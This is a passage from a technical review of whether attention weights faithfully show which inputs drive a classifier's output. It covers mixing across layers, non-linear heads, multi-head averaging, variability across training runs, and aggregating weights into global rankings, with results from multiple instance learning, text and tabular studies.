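The model also has only one layer, with no skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and no extra non-linear steps. Lopardo and colleagues say that adding skip connections would be easy, but that approximation errors could build up over several layers. They tried a six-layer classifier with an accuracy of 82.2% and compared LIME with the average attention in its first layer. For one negative review, the correlation was −0.424, or 0.672 when they ignored the signs of the LIME coefficients, but a single review can't show how strong the relation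 usually is. They attribute the negative correlation to the review's negative label, since words supporting that label have negative coefficients but positive attention weights.

They conclude that gradients and LIME can give more useful insights than attention weights. The theorems show that these methods take the output layer into account, but not whether ranking words with them finds the relevant ones more often.

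### Items that already contain other items

In many networks, an earlier layer combines the items before the final attention layer weights them. Suppose it replaces item 1's vector with 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ and leaves item 2's vector as x₂. If the final attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the average is

0.9(0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂) + 0.1x₂ = 0.18x₁ + 0.82x₂

Item 1 has 90% of the final attention, but item 2 supplies 82% of the average. More generally, if mᵢⱼ is the share of original item j in mixed vector i, then the share of item j in the average is

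a₁m₁ⱼ + a₂m₂ⱼ + … + aₘmₘⱼ

The classifier in *Multi-Attention Multiple Instance Learning* (2021) mixes each patch with its neighbours before the final attention layer. A high final weight therefore refers to a small area of the image, which may be good enough for a pathologist who wants to know where to look. A transformer can mix in information from anywhere on the slide, so the patch with the highest weight may be far from the tissue that produced the evidence.

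A common correction, attention rollout, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much of each input item reaches the output. Chraki and colleagues used it to rank digits by their importance to TransMIL, a transformer classifier. In the task with consecutive digits, rollout's AUPRC for finding supporting digits was 0.815, compared with 0.769 for ordinary attention pooling. When opposing digits also counted, its score was only 0.617, about the same as ordinary pooling (0.615). Rollout can track how the layers mix items, but it multiplies non-negative numbers, so it can't show whether a digit supports or opposes the prediction.

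*xMIL* (2024) addresses both problems with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. The method separates positive from negative evidence and accounts for interactions between items. It works on both attention pooling and TransMIL without changes to the classifier.

### Later layers that change an item's effect

The output also stops being an exact sum of the items' contributions when the final classifier is not linear. Suppose the network takes the attention-weighted average of the items, z, and outputs z − 1 if that is positive, or 0 otherwise. Two items have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 1 and 2, so z is 1.1 and the output is 0.1. Removing the first item raises z to 2 and the output to 1, while removing the second lowers z to 1 and the output to 0, so the output is positive only because of the item with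 a tenth of the attention. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) describes the same problem in pathology, where patches with low attention can still contribute substantially because of non-linear steps in the network.

Additive multiple instance learning avoids the problem by changing the order of the steps. As *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) explains, the network multiplies each patch vector by its attention weight and passes it through a patch classifier ψ separately. The output is the sum of the results:

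s = ψ(a₁h₁) + ψ(a₂h₂) + … + ψ(aₘhₘ)

Even if ψ is non-linear, each term is an exact, signed contribution. The additive design therefore makes it possible to compare weights directly with contributions in the same trained classifier, as Chraki and colleagues did in their digit experiments. The table gives the AUPRC for supporting digits and the average for supporting and opposing digits.

| Ranking in the additive classifier | Pairs: supporting | Pairs: both | 8 and 9: supporting | 8 and 9: both |
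|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.643 | 0.635 | 0.821 | 0.534 |
| Patch contributions | 0.667 | 0.676 | 0.764 | 0.768 |

The clearest gain is in the task with 8s and 9s, where contributions did much better than attention weights when opposing digits also counted. When only supporting digits counted, contributions were slightly better in one task and worse in the other, and the results for the 8s and 9s varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.12 for the weights and 0.15 for the contributions. The additive classifier was also somewhat worse than ordinary attention pooling at classifying whole collections, with an AUROC of 0.810 against 0.857 in the pairs task and 0.970 against 0.991 in the other.

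### Averaging over heads

A network with several attention heads gives each item several weights, and people usually take the mean or the maximum. Either can rank items in the opposite order from their contributions. Suppose item 1 has weights of 0.9 and 0.3 in two heads, and item 2 has 0.1 and 0.7. The output layer gives both items a score of 0 in the first head and 2 in the second, then averages the heads. Item 1 has the higher mean weight, 0.6 against 0.4, and the higher maximum. But item 1 contributes 0.3 and item 2 contributes 0.7, because the first head has no effect on the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit a coefficient to each head, which could correct this by giving the first head a coefficient near zero.

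Lopardo and colleagues show a similar disagreement in a trained sentiment classifier. In one text, every method they compared, including attention, marked "questionable" as highly significant. But the mean and maximum attention weights ranked "popular" first, while the gradient methods and LIME ranked other words first. Only LIME and gradient × input showed that "questionable" counted against a positive classification.

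### Weight and contribution in large language models

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured how well attention weights match contributions inside Llama-3.1-8B. They define a token's contribution by how far its weighted value vector points in the same direction as the output of the attention layer:

contribution weight = attention weight × relative length × alignment

Relative length is the length of the token's value vector divided by the length of the output vector. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For one output, the contribution weights sum to one over all tokens and heads, and they can be negative.

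The next table shows how much of the variation in contribution weights each quantity explains on ordinary web text. A value of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Quantity | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.055 | 0.449 |
| Attention weight × relative length | 0.489 | 0.579 |
| Attention weight × alignment | 0.305 | 0.834 |

Attention weights explained almost none of the variation in contribution over all tokens, mainly because of the first token. On average, it received 71% of the attention but accounted for 14% of the contribution. For the other tokens, attention weights explained a little under half the variation. Multiplying the weights by vector length, the correction that LiT5-Score uses, helped much less than multiplying them by alignment.

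Cunningham and Cirone then set the value vectors of high-ranked tokens to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They did not remove the first token or others with nearly the same direction. In four language models, removing tokens in order of contribution weight generally worsened prediction more than removing them in order of attention.

When they allowed the first token to be removed, deleting tokens by attention rank removed it early, and the models' performance collapsed at once. They treat this as a mistake in the attention ranking, because the first token carries little meaning. But a deletion test is usually meant to find the items whose removal changes the output most, and by that standard the first token is very important. It resembles item 1 in the three-item example, which has a small contribution but a large removal effect. Cunningham and Cirone's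 explanation supports this reading. They found that the first token's value vector tends to point away from those of the other tokens, and propose that it offsets the combined effect of many small attention weights. The model's predictions got steadily worse as they shrank this vector.

Their measure also doesn't carry over directly to a classifier, because an item with a large share of the attention output doesn't necessarily have a large share of the classifier's score. In the earlier example, with value vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 3), the average is (0, 1), so the third item gets a contribution weight of 1 and the others get 0. But the classifier used only the first number, so the third item contributed nothing to its score. A ranking for a particular label should be based on each item's contribution along the direction the classifier uses for that label.

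### Attention weights that signal the label

In all the cases so far, the vectors carry the information and the attention layer only sets how much of each to pass on. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, show that the pattern of weights can also carry information. A network could put its attention on the first word of every favourable review and the last word of every unfavourable one. The layers after attention could then predict the label from the position of the weight, whatever the two words were. Bai and colleagues call this a combinatorial shortcut.

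To demonstrate this, they added four tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every IMDB film review. Because all four appear in every review, their presence can't help predict whether a review is positive or negative. The network could attend only to these tokens and the first five tokens of the review, but it computed the attention weights using the whole review. They kept the word vectors fixed and averaged the results over ten training runs.

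With a simple sum after the attention layer, the network put 68.0% of its attention on "A" in favourable reviews and only 0.1% in unfavourable ones. In unfavourable reviews, "B", "C" and "D" together received 93.4%. Bai and colleagues suggest that this happened because the vector for "A" is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", and the other three vectors are closer to "bad".

They also tried adding a recurrent convolutional network, which takes word order into account, after the attention layer. The next table shows the total attention on the four added tokens, including the results of two corrections. Equal weights on all nine tokens would give those four 44% of the attention.

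| Training method | Layer after attention | Favourable reviews | Unfavourable reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sum | 68.3% | 93.5% |
| Ordinary | Recurrent convolutional | 17.0% | 85.2% |
| Random attention first | Sum | 6.9% | 20.6% |
| Random attention first | Recurrent convolutional | 2.6% | 15.7% |
| Reweighted examples | Sum | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| Reweighted examples | Recurrent convolutional | 20.5% | 20.8% |

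The first correction trains the later layers with random attention weights, freezes those layers, and then trains the attention layer. The later layers can't learn a code based on attention, because random weights carry no information about the label. The second correction gives each training example a weight of P(y)/P(y|m), where y is the label and m is the pattern of attention. If the pattern makes the correct label easy to guess, the example counts for less. With the recurrent convolutional network, the second correction slightly raised the attention on the added tokens in favourable reviews, but it almost removed the difference between the two kinds of review.

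The experiment favored a shortcut unusually strongly, since the first five tokens of a review may contain little information about the verdict. It shows that shortcuts can occur, but not how common they are in ordinary classifiers.

Bai and colleagues found further signs of the problem in L2X, a method that trains a network to select the few inputs that best explain another model's prediction. They measured how often that model reached the same prediction from the selected inputs alone. On IMDB, with ten words selected per review, agreement was 89.2%. When the selector also received the model's original prediction, which should have made its task easier, agreement fell to 48.8%, and the selector often chose meaningless words. Random attention raised agreement to 97.1%, and reweighting raised it to 94.3%. Random attention was less reliable on images. For handwritten 3s and 8s, it lowered agreement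 from 94.9% to 66.3%, while reweighting raised it to 99.8%.

Multiplying weights by item scores can't correct this kind of ranking. In the version with a simple sum, "A" may contribute most to a favourable prediction, so a ranking by contribution would also put it first. The evidence for the verdict is in the words the network used to compute the weights. Finding those words requires deleting words from the original review and recomputing the attention weights.

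Basic attention pooling leaves much less room for such a code, because the scoring network scores each item separately. The logits for "A" and "B" would each stay the same from review to review, so the ratio of their weights could not change with the verdict. Adding a recurrent network or a transformer before the attention layer removes this constraint, because the vectors for "A" and "B" can then carry information from the rest of the review.

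## Do equally accurate classifiers rank the same items highest?

Two classifiers can label every example identically and still rank the items in opposite orders. Training compares only the predicted label with the true one, so it does not directly favor one ranking over another when both lead to the same labels.

### Why example labels leave the weights open

Suppose an example has 250 items, and each item's vector is a single number, 1 if the item is relevant and 0 if it is not. The next table shows the weighted average that reaches the final classifier for three ways of weighting the items.

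| Weighting | AUROC of the ranking | Average with 125 relevant items | Average with one relevant item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant items get five times the weight | 1 | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| All items get equal weight | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| Irrelevant items get five times the weight | 0 | 0.17 | 0.0008 |

A negative example has no relevant items, so its average is 0 under every weighting. If positive examples have 125 relevant items, a final classifier that labels an example positive whenever its average exceeds 0.1 is always right, even when the ranking is completely reversed.

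The classifier has much less freedom in how it weights the items when only one is relevant. If each item's number also varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the equally weighted average would have a standard deviation of about 0.06. That is small compared with 0.50 but large enough to hide a difference of 0.004. The classifier would then have to give the relevant item a large weight to predict the label, so training would favour a good ranking.

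*On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* (2014) describes a related problem for classifiers that label each item separately. If an example contains more than one positive item, missing one of them does not change the example's label, but a single false alarm changes the label of a negative example. Example labels therefore give little information about missed items when there are many relevant ones.

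Wiegreffe and Pinter produced accurate classifiers with different attention by rewarding the difference. Haab and colleagues tested how often ordinary training, without that reward, produces poor rankings.

### The same classifier trained a hundred times

Haab and colleagues used attention pooling on synthetic examples of 250 items each, drawn from three kinds of data:

- Gaussian data, in which each item is four random numbers. Irrelevant items centre on (0, 0, 0, 0), population 1 on (1, 1, 1, 1) and population 2 on (−1, 1, 1, 1), all with a standard deviation of 1.
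- Handwritten digits, in which population 1 is the digit 3, population 2 is the digit 9 and the other digits are irrelevant.
- Single cells from breast tumours, each described by 27 protein measurements. Populations 1 and 2 are two types of basal cell, which indicate more dangerous tumours, and the irrelevant items are luminal cells.

Haab and colleagues labelled the examples under three separate rules, which counted an example as positive if it contained population 1, both populations, or exactly one of the two. Relevant items were plentiful, with the relevant and irrelevant populations equally likely under the first rule and each relevant population having a probability of 0.3 under the other two. They report that other proportions gave similar results unless a population was extremely rare or the examples were very small.

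For each of the nine tasks, they tried many combinations of settings, such as learning rate and layer size, and kept the five configurations with the best validation accuracy. They trained each configuration 100 times from different random starting points, which produced 4,500 classifiers. They called a configuration bad if at least 10% of its runs found the relevant items with an AUROC below 0.65.

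The last column of the table shows the largest gap between the best and worst AUROC within any one configuration, counting only the most accurate tenth of that configuration's runs.

| Data | Positive if the example contains | Mean AUROC | Bad configurations | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Population 1 | 0.75 | 1 of 5 | 0.74 |
| Gaussian | Both populations | 0.59 | 5 of 5 | 0.69 |
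| Gaussian | Exactly one of the two | 0.72 | 5 of 5 | 0.28 |
| Digits | Population 1 | 0.80 | 0 of 5 | 0.41 |
| Digits | Both populations | 0.69 | 2 of 5 | 0.42 |
| Digits | Exactly one of the two | 0.84 | 2 of 5 | 0.83 |
| Cells | Population 1 | 0.76 | 1 of 5 | 0.62 |
| Cells | Both populations | 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0.81 |
| Cells | Exactly one of the two | 0.77 | 3 of 5 | 0.63 |

Attention usually carried information about relevance. Because the Gaussian populations overlap, even the best possible ranking under the one-population rule would average only about 0.92, so some of the means are closer to the best possible result than they appear.

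The gaps are more worrying for anyone who trains a single classifier. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, a gap of 0.83 means the worst run scored at most 0.17. That run ranked irrelevant digits above relevant ones in at least 83% of pairs, much worse than guessing. Another configuration for the same task had a gap of only 0.06, but a researcher without relevance labels could not have known which configuration to choose.

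The low scores under the rule that requires both populations are harder to interpret, because Haab and colleagues counted both as relevant. A classifier that ranked all of population 1 first and all of population 2 last would score about 0.5, the same as random attention, although its weights would identify one population perfectly. Such a ranking can't explain the failures under the one-population rule. In one example they plot for that rule, the bad classifier weighted most items nearly equally and gave high weights to a small minority, not all of them relevant.

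### Why validation accuracy missed the failures

With Gaussian data and the one-population rule, every run of the five configurations reached 100% validation accuracy, so accuracy could not be used to tell good rankings from bad ones. The task is easy even without selective attention. The two populations' centres are a distance of 2 apart, so making half the items in an example relevant moves their unweighted average by 1, which is about 16 times the average's random variation in a negative example.

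In the digit tasks and the remaining cell tasks, the mean rank correlation between validation accuracy and AUROC for relevant items was between −0.03 and 0.12. It was 0.50 and 0.65 in the two harder Gaussian tasks, so discarding the less accurate runs there would remove some bad rankings. But even the most accurate runs differed in AUROC by up to 0.69 when the rule required both populations.

Real scans can show the same mismatch. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, trained classifiers to detect blood clots in the lungs from chest CT scans, using one label per scan. They compared ordinary attention pooling with a version trained to push its weights towards a bell curve over neighbouring slices. The centre and width of the curve come from the classifier's own attention to each scan. Ordinary attention and the modified version classified scans about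 equally well, with AUROCs of 0.664 and 0.678, but the modified version was much better at finding the relevant slices, with an AUROC of 0.866 compared with 0.558. Across three train/test splits, the slice AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.086 for ordinary attention and 0.005 for the modified version.

### Averaging the weights of 20 classifiers

Haab and colleagues address this problem by training several classifiers and averaging each item's weights. They tried averaging over 20 runs of one configuration and over 20 classifiers drawn from several configurations. The table gives the share of rankings with an AUROC of 0.65 or less.

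| Data | Positive if the example contains | One classifier | 20 runs, one configuration | 20 classifiers, several configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Population 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Gaussian | Both populations | 69.3% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
| Gaussian | Exactly one of the two | 42.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | Population 1 | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | Both populations | 12.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
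| Digits | Exactly one of the two | 11.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells | Population 1 | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells | Both populations | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells | Exactly one of the two | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |

Averaging runs of a single configuration failed badly for some configurations, so mixing configurations is safer. With mixed configurations, averaging failed only for the rule that requires both populations, on Gaussian data and digits. Haab and colleagues suspect that the classifiers in those cases differed too much in which items they weighted. They suggest majority voting instead of averaging but did not test it.

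Another reason to prefer voting is that, with averaging, a single classifier can put an irrelevant item first. An equal share of the attention among 250 items is 0.004. If one of 20 classifiers puts half its attention on an irrelevant item, it adds 0.025 to that item's average, which can be enough to rank it first even if the other 19 give it almost no attention. With 125 relevant and 125 irrelevant items, moving one irrelevant item from last place to first lowers the AUROC by only 0.008, so a failure rate of 0% in the table doesn't guarantee that the first few items are relevant.

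A user can guard against this by reporting how often each item appears among the top k. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting this frequency, or a standard deviation, with any feature ranking averaged over models. They trained pools of 100 networks and compared the top features of equally accurate pairs on inputs where both networks predicted the same class. On tabular data, the top features generally overlapped least when the networks started from different random weights. Changing only the order of the training data, or which units the network randomly switched off during training, had less effect. They ranked features by gradients and similar methods, not by attention, so retraining can change those kinds of rankings too.

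### Accurate classifiers that select the wrong item

Having few relevant items doesn't guarantee a good ranking either, because the final classifier can learn to compensate for bad attention. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) studies examples with one item that determines the label and eight background items. It measures how often the decisive item gets the highest weight, which would happen 11% of the time by chance.

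In one constructed case with three classes, each item is a point in a plane. The trained scoring network ranked the decisive items of two classes above the background items, but ranked those of the third class mostly below them. The averages for third-class examples therefore consisted mostly of background and fell in a separate region of the plane, which the final classifier learned to assign to the third class. The classifier labelled every example correctly, but attention selected the decisive item in only about 67% of them.

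Pandey and colleagues constructed two other cases in which the classifier was 100% accurate but the scoring network selected the correct item about 70% of the time. In one, the scoring network was linear and too simple to separate the decisive items from the background. In the other, the final classifier was powerful enough to recognise the classes from nearly equal averages before the scoring network had learned to find the decisive item.

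They then built a larger test from small photographs. Each example had one picture of a car, plane or bird, which determined the label, and eight pictures of other things. The next table compares softmax with other ways of computing the weights. Sparsemax gives many items a weight of exactly zero, and spherical softmax squares the logits instead of exponentiating them. The classifiers averaged either the pictures themselves or features from the sixth layer of the scoring network.

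| Weights | Accuracy, averaging pictures | Correct selection | Accuracy, averaging features | Correct selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 95.1% | 86.2% |
| Softmax with a penalty for spread-out weights | 94.8% | 80.0% | 95.4% | 83.6% |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 95.1% | 91.3% |

Accuracy stayed within two percentage points throughout the table, while correct selection varied by almost 12. Sparsemax improved selection when the classifier averaged pictures but not when it averaged features, so sparse weights do not always help. In preliminary experiments, Pandey and colleagues noticed that the weights were usually spread out when the classifier was accurate but selected the wrong item. Evenly spread weights may therefore be a way to detect poor selection without relevance labels.

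Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, explain why training can stop before attention improves. Let p(x) be the probability that the final classifier gives the correct class for an input x. Ordinary attention averages the items before classifying them, and its loss is

loss = −log p(a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ)

An alternative classifies each item separately and then averages the probabilities:

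loss = −log(a₁p(x₁) + … + aₘp(xₘ))

Vashisht and Ramaswamy fixed the attention weight of the decisive item and trained only the final classifier. The ordinary loss eventually reached zero even for moderately large weights, because the classifier learned to recognise averages that mixed the decisive item with the others. Once the loss is near zero, training does little to shift attention towards the decisive item.

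The alternative loss can't reach zero on a large dataset unless attention is fully on the decisive item, because background items appear with every label. With three equally common classes and a weight of 0.6 on the decisive item, the best average probability for the correct label is 0.6 + 0.4/3, or 0.73, giving a loss of 0.31. In their experiments, this loss often produced noticeably more examples with both the right label and a high weight on the right item. It takes more computation because the final classifier runs once per item instead of once per example.

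These failures don't contradict Wu and colleagues' proof that attention selects the decisive word. In their model, the vector that turns the average into a prediction stays fixed, and the word vectors change for only one training step, after which only attention is trained. The later part of the model therefore can't adapt to poor attention as Pandey and colleagues' classifiers did.

### When the rankings agree

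Agreement between runs is easy to measure without relevance labels, but it can't establish that a ranking is right. In *Label Stability in Multiple Instance Learning*, which predates attention pooling, Cheplygina, Sørensen and colleagues (2017) used classifiers that label individual regions of lung scans. They trained ten versions of one classifier, each on a random 80% of the training scans. All ten correctly labelled one patient's scan as diseased but disagreed about many of its 50 regions. The classifiers also consistently marked one region as healthy when it had emphysema, a form of lung damage. Cheplygina and colleagues note that a classifier that marks every region as diseased would be perfectly stable.

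Attention weights can also be consistently misleading. In Chraki and colleagues' task with 8s and 9s, ordinary attention's score for finding supporting and opposing digits had a standard deviation of only 0.001 over ten runs, so retraining would not have revealed that attention ranked opposing digits near the top.

Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) found in *ASMIL* that attention to a tissue slide can keep shifting from one pass through the training data to the next, so the ranking also depends on when training stops. To reduce this shifting, they train the attention layer to stay close to a copy of itself whose parameters are a moving average of the layer's own. Adding this copy to ordinary attention pooling raised the F1 score on CAMELYON16 from 0.914 to 0.951. Their stability measure compares successive stages of a single run, so a low value doesn't show that separate runs would agree or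 that the highest-ranked patches contain tumour.

A ranking based only on position would be the same for every classifier. Harvey and colleagues tested one that ignores the image and gives the middle slice of every scan the highest weight, with weights falling towards both ends. Its AUROC for finding relevant slices was higher than that of ordinary attention on all three types of scan.

| Ranking | Head | Chest | Abdomen |
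|---|---|---|---|
| Position alone | 0.850 | 0.780 | 0.573 |
| Ordinary attention | 0.736 | 0.558 | 0.526 |

The position ranking does well because relevant slices are more common near the middle of these scans. But it puts the same slices first in every scan, and those are the wrong ones for a patient whose only bleeding is near the top of the head.

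## Can weights from single examples be averaged into a global ranking?

Even when attention weights rank the items correctly in every example, averaging them over a dataset can give a misleading ranking. Each weight is a share of one example's attention, so it depends on the other items in that example as well as on the item itself. Averaging is safest for tabular data, where every example contains the same features. Words and types of image patch appear with different items, in examples of different sizes, and at different frequencies, all of which affect the average.

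### Competition, example size and frequency

Suppose item A has an attention logit of 2 and always appears beside an item with a logit of 4. Its weight is

exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(4)) = 0.12

Item B has a logit of 1 and always appears beside an item with a logit of 0, so its weight is 0.73. Averaging the weights ranks B far above A, although A would get the larger weight if the two appeared together.

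The low score correctly describes how much attention A receives in this dataset, because the classifier takes only 12% of its average from A in these examples. But it doesn't show how strongly the scoring network favours A, and it would change in a dataset where A appeared beside weaker items.

Sun and Lu averaged each word's attention weight over short film review texts. Words associated with one verdict usually had higher averages than neutral words, but a few neutral words also had very high averages. One was "progress", from the text "is this progress". All three words had negative logits, but "progress" had the highest and therefore got the largest weight.

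The shortness of that text also matters. Under equal weighting, an item gets 0.2 among 5 items and 0.01 among 100, so a word that occurs mostly in short texts gets a high average even if the classifier never favours it. Multiplying each weight by the number of items, m, turns both values into 1:

m × aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (average of exp(eⱼ) over the example)

This corrects for how many other items there are, but not for how strong they are. A's score becomes 0.24 and B's becomes 1.46, so B still ranks first. It can also overcorrect. If a decisive item receives 90% of the attention regardless of the example's length, it scores 4.5 among 5 items and 90 among 100, so a few long examples can dominate its average.

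A less extreme correction divides an item's total weight by the total it would get under equal weighting. For one example of each size, the decisive item scores 1.8/0.21, or 8.6, compared with an average of 47 from multiplication. *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis* (2020) makes this comparison for groups of words and reports that all the attention heads appeared to give strongly emotional words more weight than equal weighting would.

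Differences in word frequency can also distort the ranking, whether the weights are summed or averaged. Suppose "the" has a weight of 0.005 in each of 10,000 occurrences, "superb" has a weight of 0.2 in each of 100, and a misspelt name occurs once with a weight of 0.6. Summing the weights puts "the" first, with 50 against 20 for "superb". Averaging them puts the misspelt name first.

*NormLime* (2019) combines many LIME explanations into one global ranking by averaging the size of each feature's coefficients over only the explanations that use that feature. This prevents a feature from ranking high just because it appears often, but a feature that appears in only one explanation gets its whole score from that explanation.

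The usual remedy is to exclude words that occur fewer than a minimum number of times. Wu and colleagues, for example, removed words that occurred fewer than 50 times from their film and business reviews. The remaining averages still aren't equally reliable. If a word's weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 20 independent occurrences has a standard error of 0.022, compared with 0.002 over 2,000. Words just above the minimum are therefore more likely than common words to reach the top by chance.

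### Using the logits instead

Sun and Lu propose ranking words by their attention logits, which they regard as a measure of absolute importance. In basic attention pooling, the scoring network processes each item separately, so a word has the same logit in every text and there is nothing to average. The size of the examples therefore has no direct effect on the ranking. The word weights that Sheikh and colleagues trained in 2016 have the same advantage. Image patches don't recur, but one can average the logits of all patches of the same type.

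Logits can still favour common words because of how training works. Wu and colleagues prove that the first training step moves a word's vector approximately in proportion to

(occurrences in positive texts − occurrences in negative texts) / total words in the dataset

A word with 600 positive and 400 negative occurrences has a difference of 200, while a word with 100 positive occurrences and no negative ones has a difference of 100. The first word moves twice as far, although the second is much better evidence for the label. When Wu and colleagues plotted their results for real reviews, they divided each word's difference by its number of occurrences, which would give these two words 0.2 and 1.

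Logits can also be comparable across a dataset without measuring relevance. Sun and Lu's classifier divides each logit by a constant, λ. With λ set to 10, positive and negative words generally had higher logits than neutral words. With λ set to 100, positive words in the short review texts had lower logits than neutral ones, yet accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 81.2%. A large λ makes the attention weights nearly equal, so the classifier relied on the words' own scores and could be accurate without good attention weights. Adding a penalty during training made the logits easier to interpret even with a large λ, but didn't noticeably improve accuracy.

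### When logits are not comparable

Adding the same number to every logit in an example leaves the weights unchanged, because the softmax cancels it. If a logit depends only on its own item, a word shared by two texts has the same logit in both, so this shift can't vary between them.

A recurrent network or a transformer that mixes the items before the attention layer removes this constraint. Two words could have logits of 2 and 1 in one text and 7 and 6 in another, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27 both times. The shift of 5 has no effect on the classifier's output, but a word's average logit may depend on such shifts.

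*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) tries to reduce the effect of this mixing by multiplying each word's vector by an additional score that is the same for that word in every text. However, the vector still contains information from other words.

Subtracting the example's average logit removes the shift but brings back the competition effect, as with the two items at the start of this section.

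| Score | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Weight × number of items | 0.24 | 1.46 |
| Logit | 2 | 1 |
| Logit minus the example's average | −1 | 0.5 |

Another approach is to fit one score per word and one constant per text to the logarithms of the weights:

log(weight) ≈ score of the word + constant for the text

The constant accounts for both the shift and the strength of the competing items. If A and B appear together with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, the fit places A one unit above B, regardless of their weights in other examples. When the encoder mixes information between words, a word's score is an average over the contexts in which it appears.

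Weights from single examples can be averaged into a global ranking only if shared items connect the examples. If A and B never appear together and no chain of shared items links their examples, adding 10 to every logit in B's examples wouldn't change any weight, so the weights can't determine whether A or B should rank higher. In ordinary text, common words usually provide the links.

### Tables with fixed columns

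In a table, each row is an example and each feature is an item. Every row has the same features, so the size and frequency effects disappear and each feature always competes with the same others. Škrlj, Džeroski and colleagues (2020) argue in *Feature Importance Estimation with Self-Attention Networks* that attention can be aggregated for tables, in contrast to text, because the features are the same in every row.

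Their classifier computes the weights for a row x as

a = softmax(Wx + b)

It multiplies each feature's value by its weight and passes the results to two further layers. The matrix W has one row and one column per feature, so a feature's logit can depend on every value in the row. They tried three global scores:

- the average weight over all rows
- the same average, counting only rows that the classifier labelled correctly
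- the softmax of the diagonal of W, which they call global attention

Global attention needs no averaging, but it uses only the diagonal of W, which shows how each feature's value changes its own logit. It therefore ignores b and the influence of the other features. Suppose there are two features with values between −1 and 1. Feature 1 has a diagonal entry of 0 and a b of 3, feature 2 has a diagonal entry of 1 and a b of 0, and the other entries of W are zero. Feature 1 then gets at least 88% of the attention in every row, but its global attention is only 0.27, compared with 0.73 for feature 2. The diagonal also depends on units, because a feature recorded in millimetres needs an entry a thousand times smaller than the same feature in metres.

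Škrlj and colleagues compared these scores with three established rankings. ReliefF favours features that differ between similar rows with different labels. Mutual information measures how much each feature alone reveals about the label. The third ranking comes from a random forest, a collection of decision trees. They compared each pair of rankings by measuring how much the top features overlapped, taking the size of the scores into account.

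Averaging over only the correctly labelled rows gave a very similar ranking to averaging over all rows. The global attention ranking was most similar to the random forest's. Overall, the attention rankings were most similar to each other, and next most similar to ReliefF's. But the ReliefF and random forest rankings differed, so similarity to either is weak evidence that a ranking is right.

In a more useful test, the researchers trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on only the top n features of each ranking. They used ten-fold cross-validation, repeatedly ranking the features on nine tenths of the rows and testing on the rest.

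| Dataset | Rows | Features | Result for attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity in lymphoma (DLBCL) | 77 | 7,070 | Ahead of all other rankings by more than 15% |
| Handwritten digits | 5,620 | 64 | Competitive |
| Chess endgames | 3,196 | 36 | Competitive |
| Synthetic data (madelon) | 4,400 | 500 | Competitive, but ReliefF was best |
| Speech in Parkinson's disease | 1,040 | 26 | ReliefF was best |
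| Biodegradability of chemicals | 328 | 62 | Weak |

Škrlj and colleagues suggest that attention did worse on smaller datasets because it had too little data to learn from. The row counts don't fit this explanation, since attention's clearest win came on a dataset with only 77 rows. That win is uncertain, because each test fold contained only seven or eight rows. The experiment supports using averaged attention to choose features for another classifier, at least in some wide tables, but it doesn't test whether the ranking reflects which features the original network relied on.

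They also generated a table with 100 features, 50 of them relevant. Attention to the features assessed as important was higher in correctly labelled positive rows than in negative ones. The published plot leaves out the other half of the features, so it doesn't show whether the relevant features outranked the irrelevant ones.

*Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (2021) tests more directly whether averaged attention reflects each feature's effect on the model. Its FT-Transformer, a transformer for tables, uses a special classification token to collect information from the features. A feature's global score is the attention this token gives it, averaged over heads, layers and rows. The paper compares these scores with a ranking from permutation tests, which shuffle one feature's values among the rows and measure how much worse the model becomes. On California Housing, a table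 with eight features, attention had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the permutation ranking, compared with 0.84 for integrated gradients. For each row, the attention score needs one run of the model, while the permutation test needs one run with the original values and one for each shuffled feature.

Some researchers use the same averages to describe relations between features. *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (2025) undoes the softmax normalisation of FT-Transformer's maps before treating them as a graph of feature relations. But weights averaged over rows don't determine the logits of the individual rows.

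Averaging can also hide a feature that matters in only a few rows, even when the columns are fixed. A feature with a weight of 0.9 in 5% of rows and 0.01 in the rest averages about 0.055, so it ranks below a feature that gets 0.06 in every row.

### Choosing which examples to average

Averaging over a relevant subgroup can bring such a feature to the top. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026) averages attention over only the test patients who satisfy a clinical rule, and notes that the weights for individual patients can be noisy. Finding features distinctive of the group also requires the average for the other patients, because a feature may receive just as much attention in those patients.

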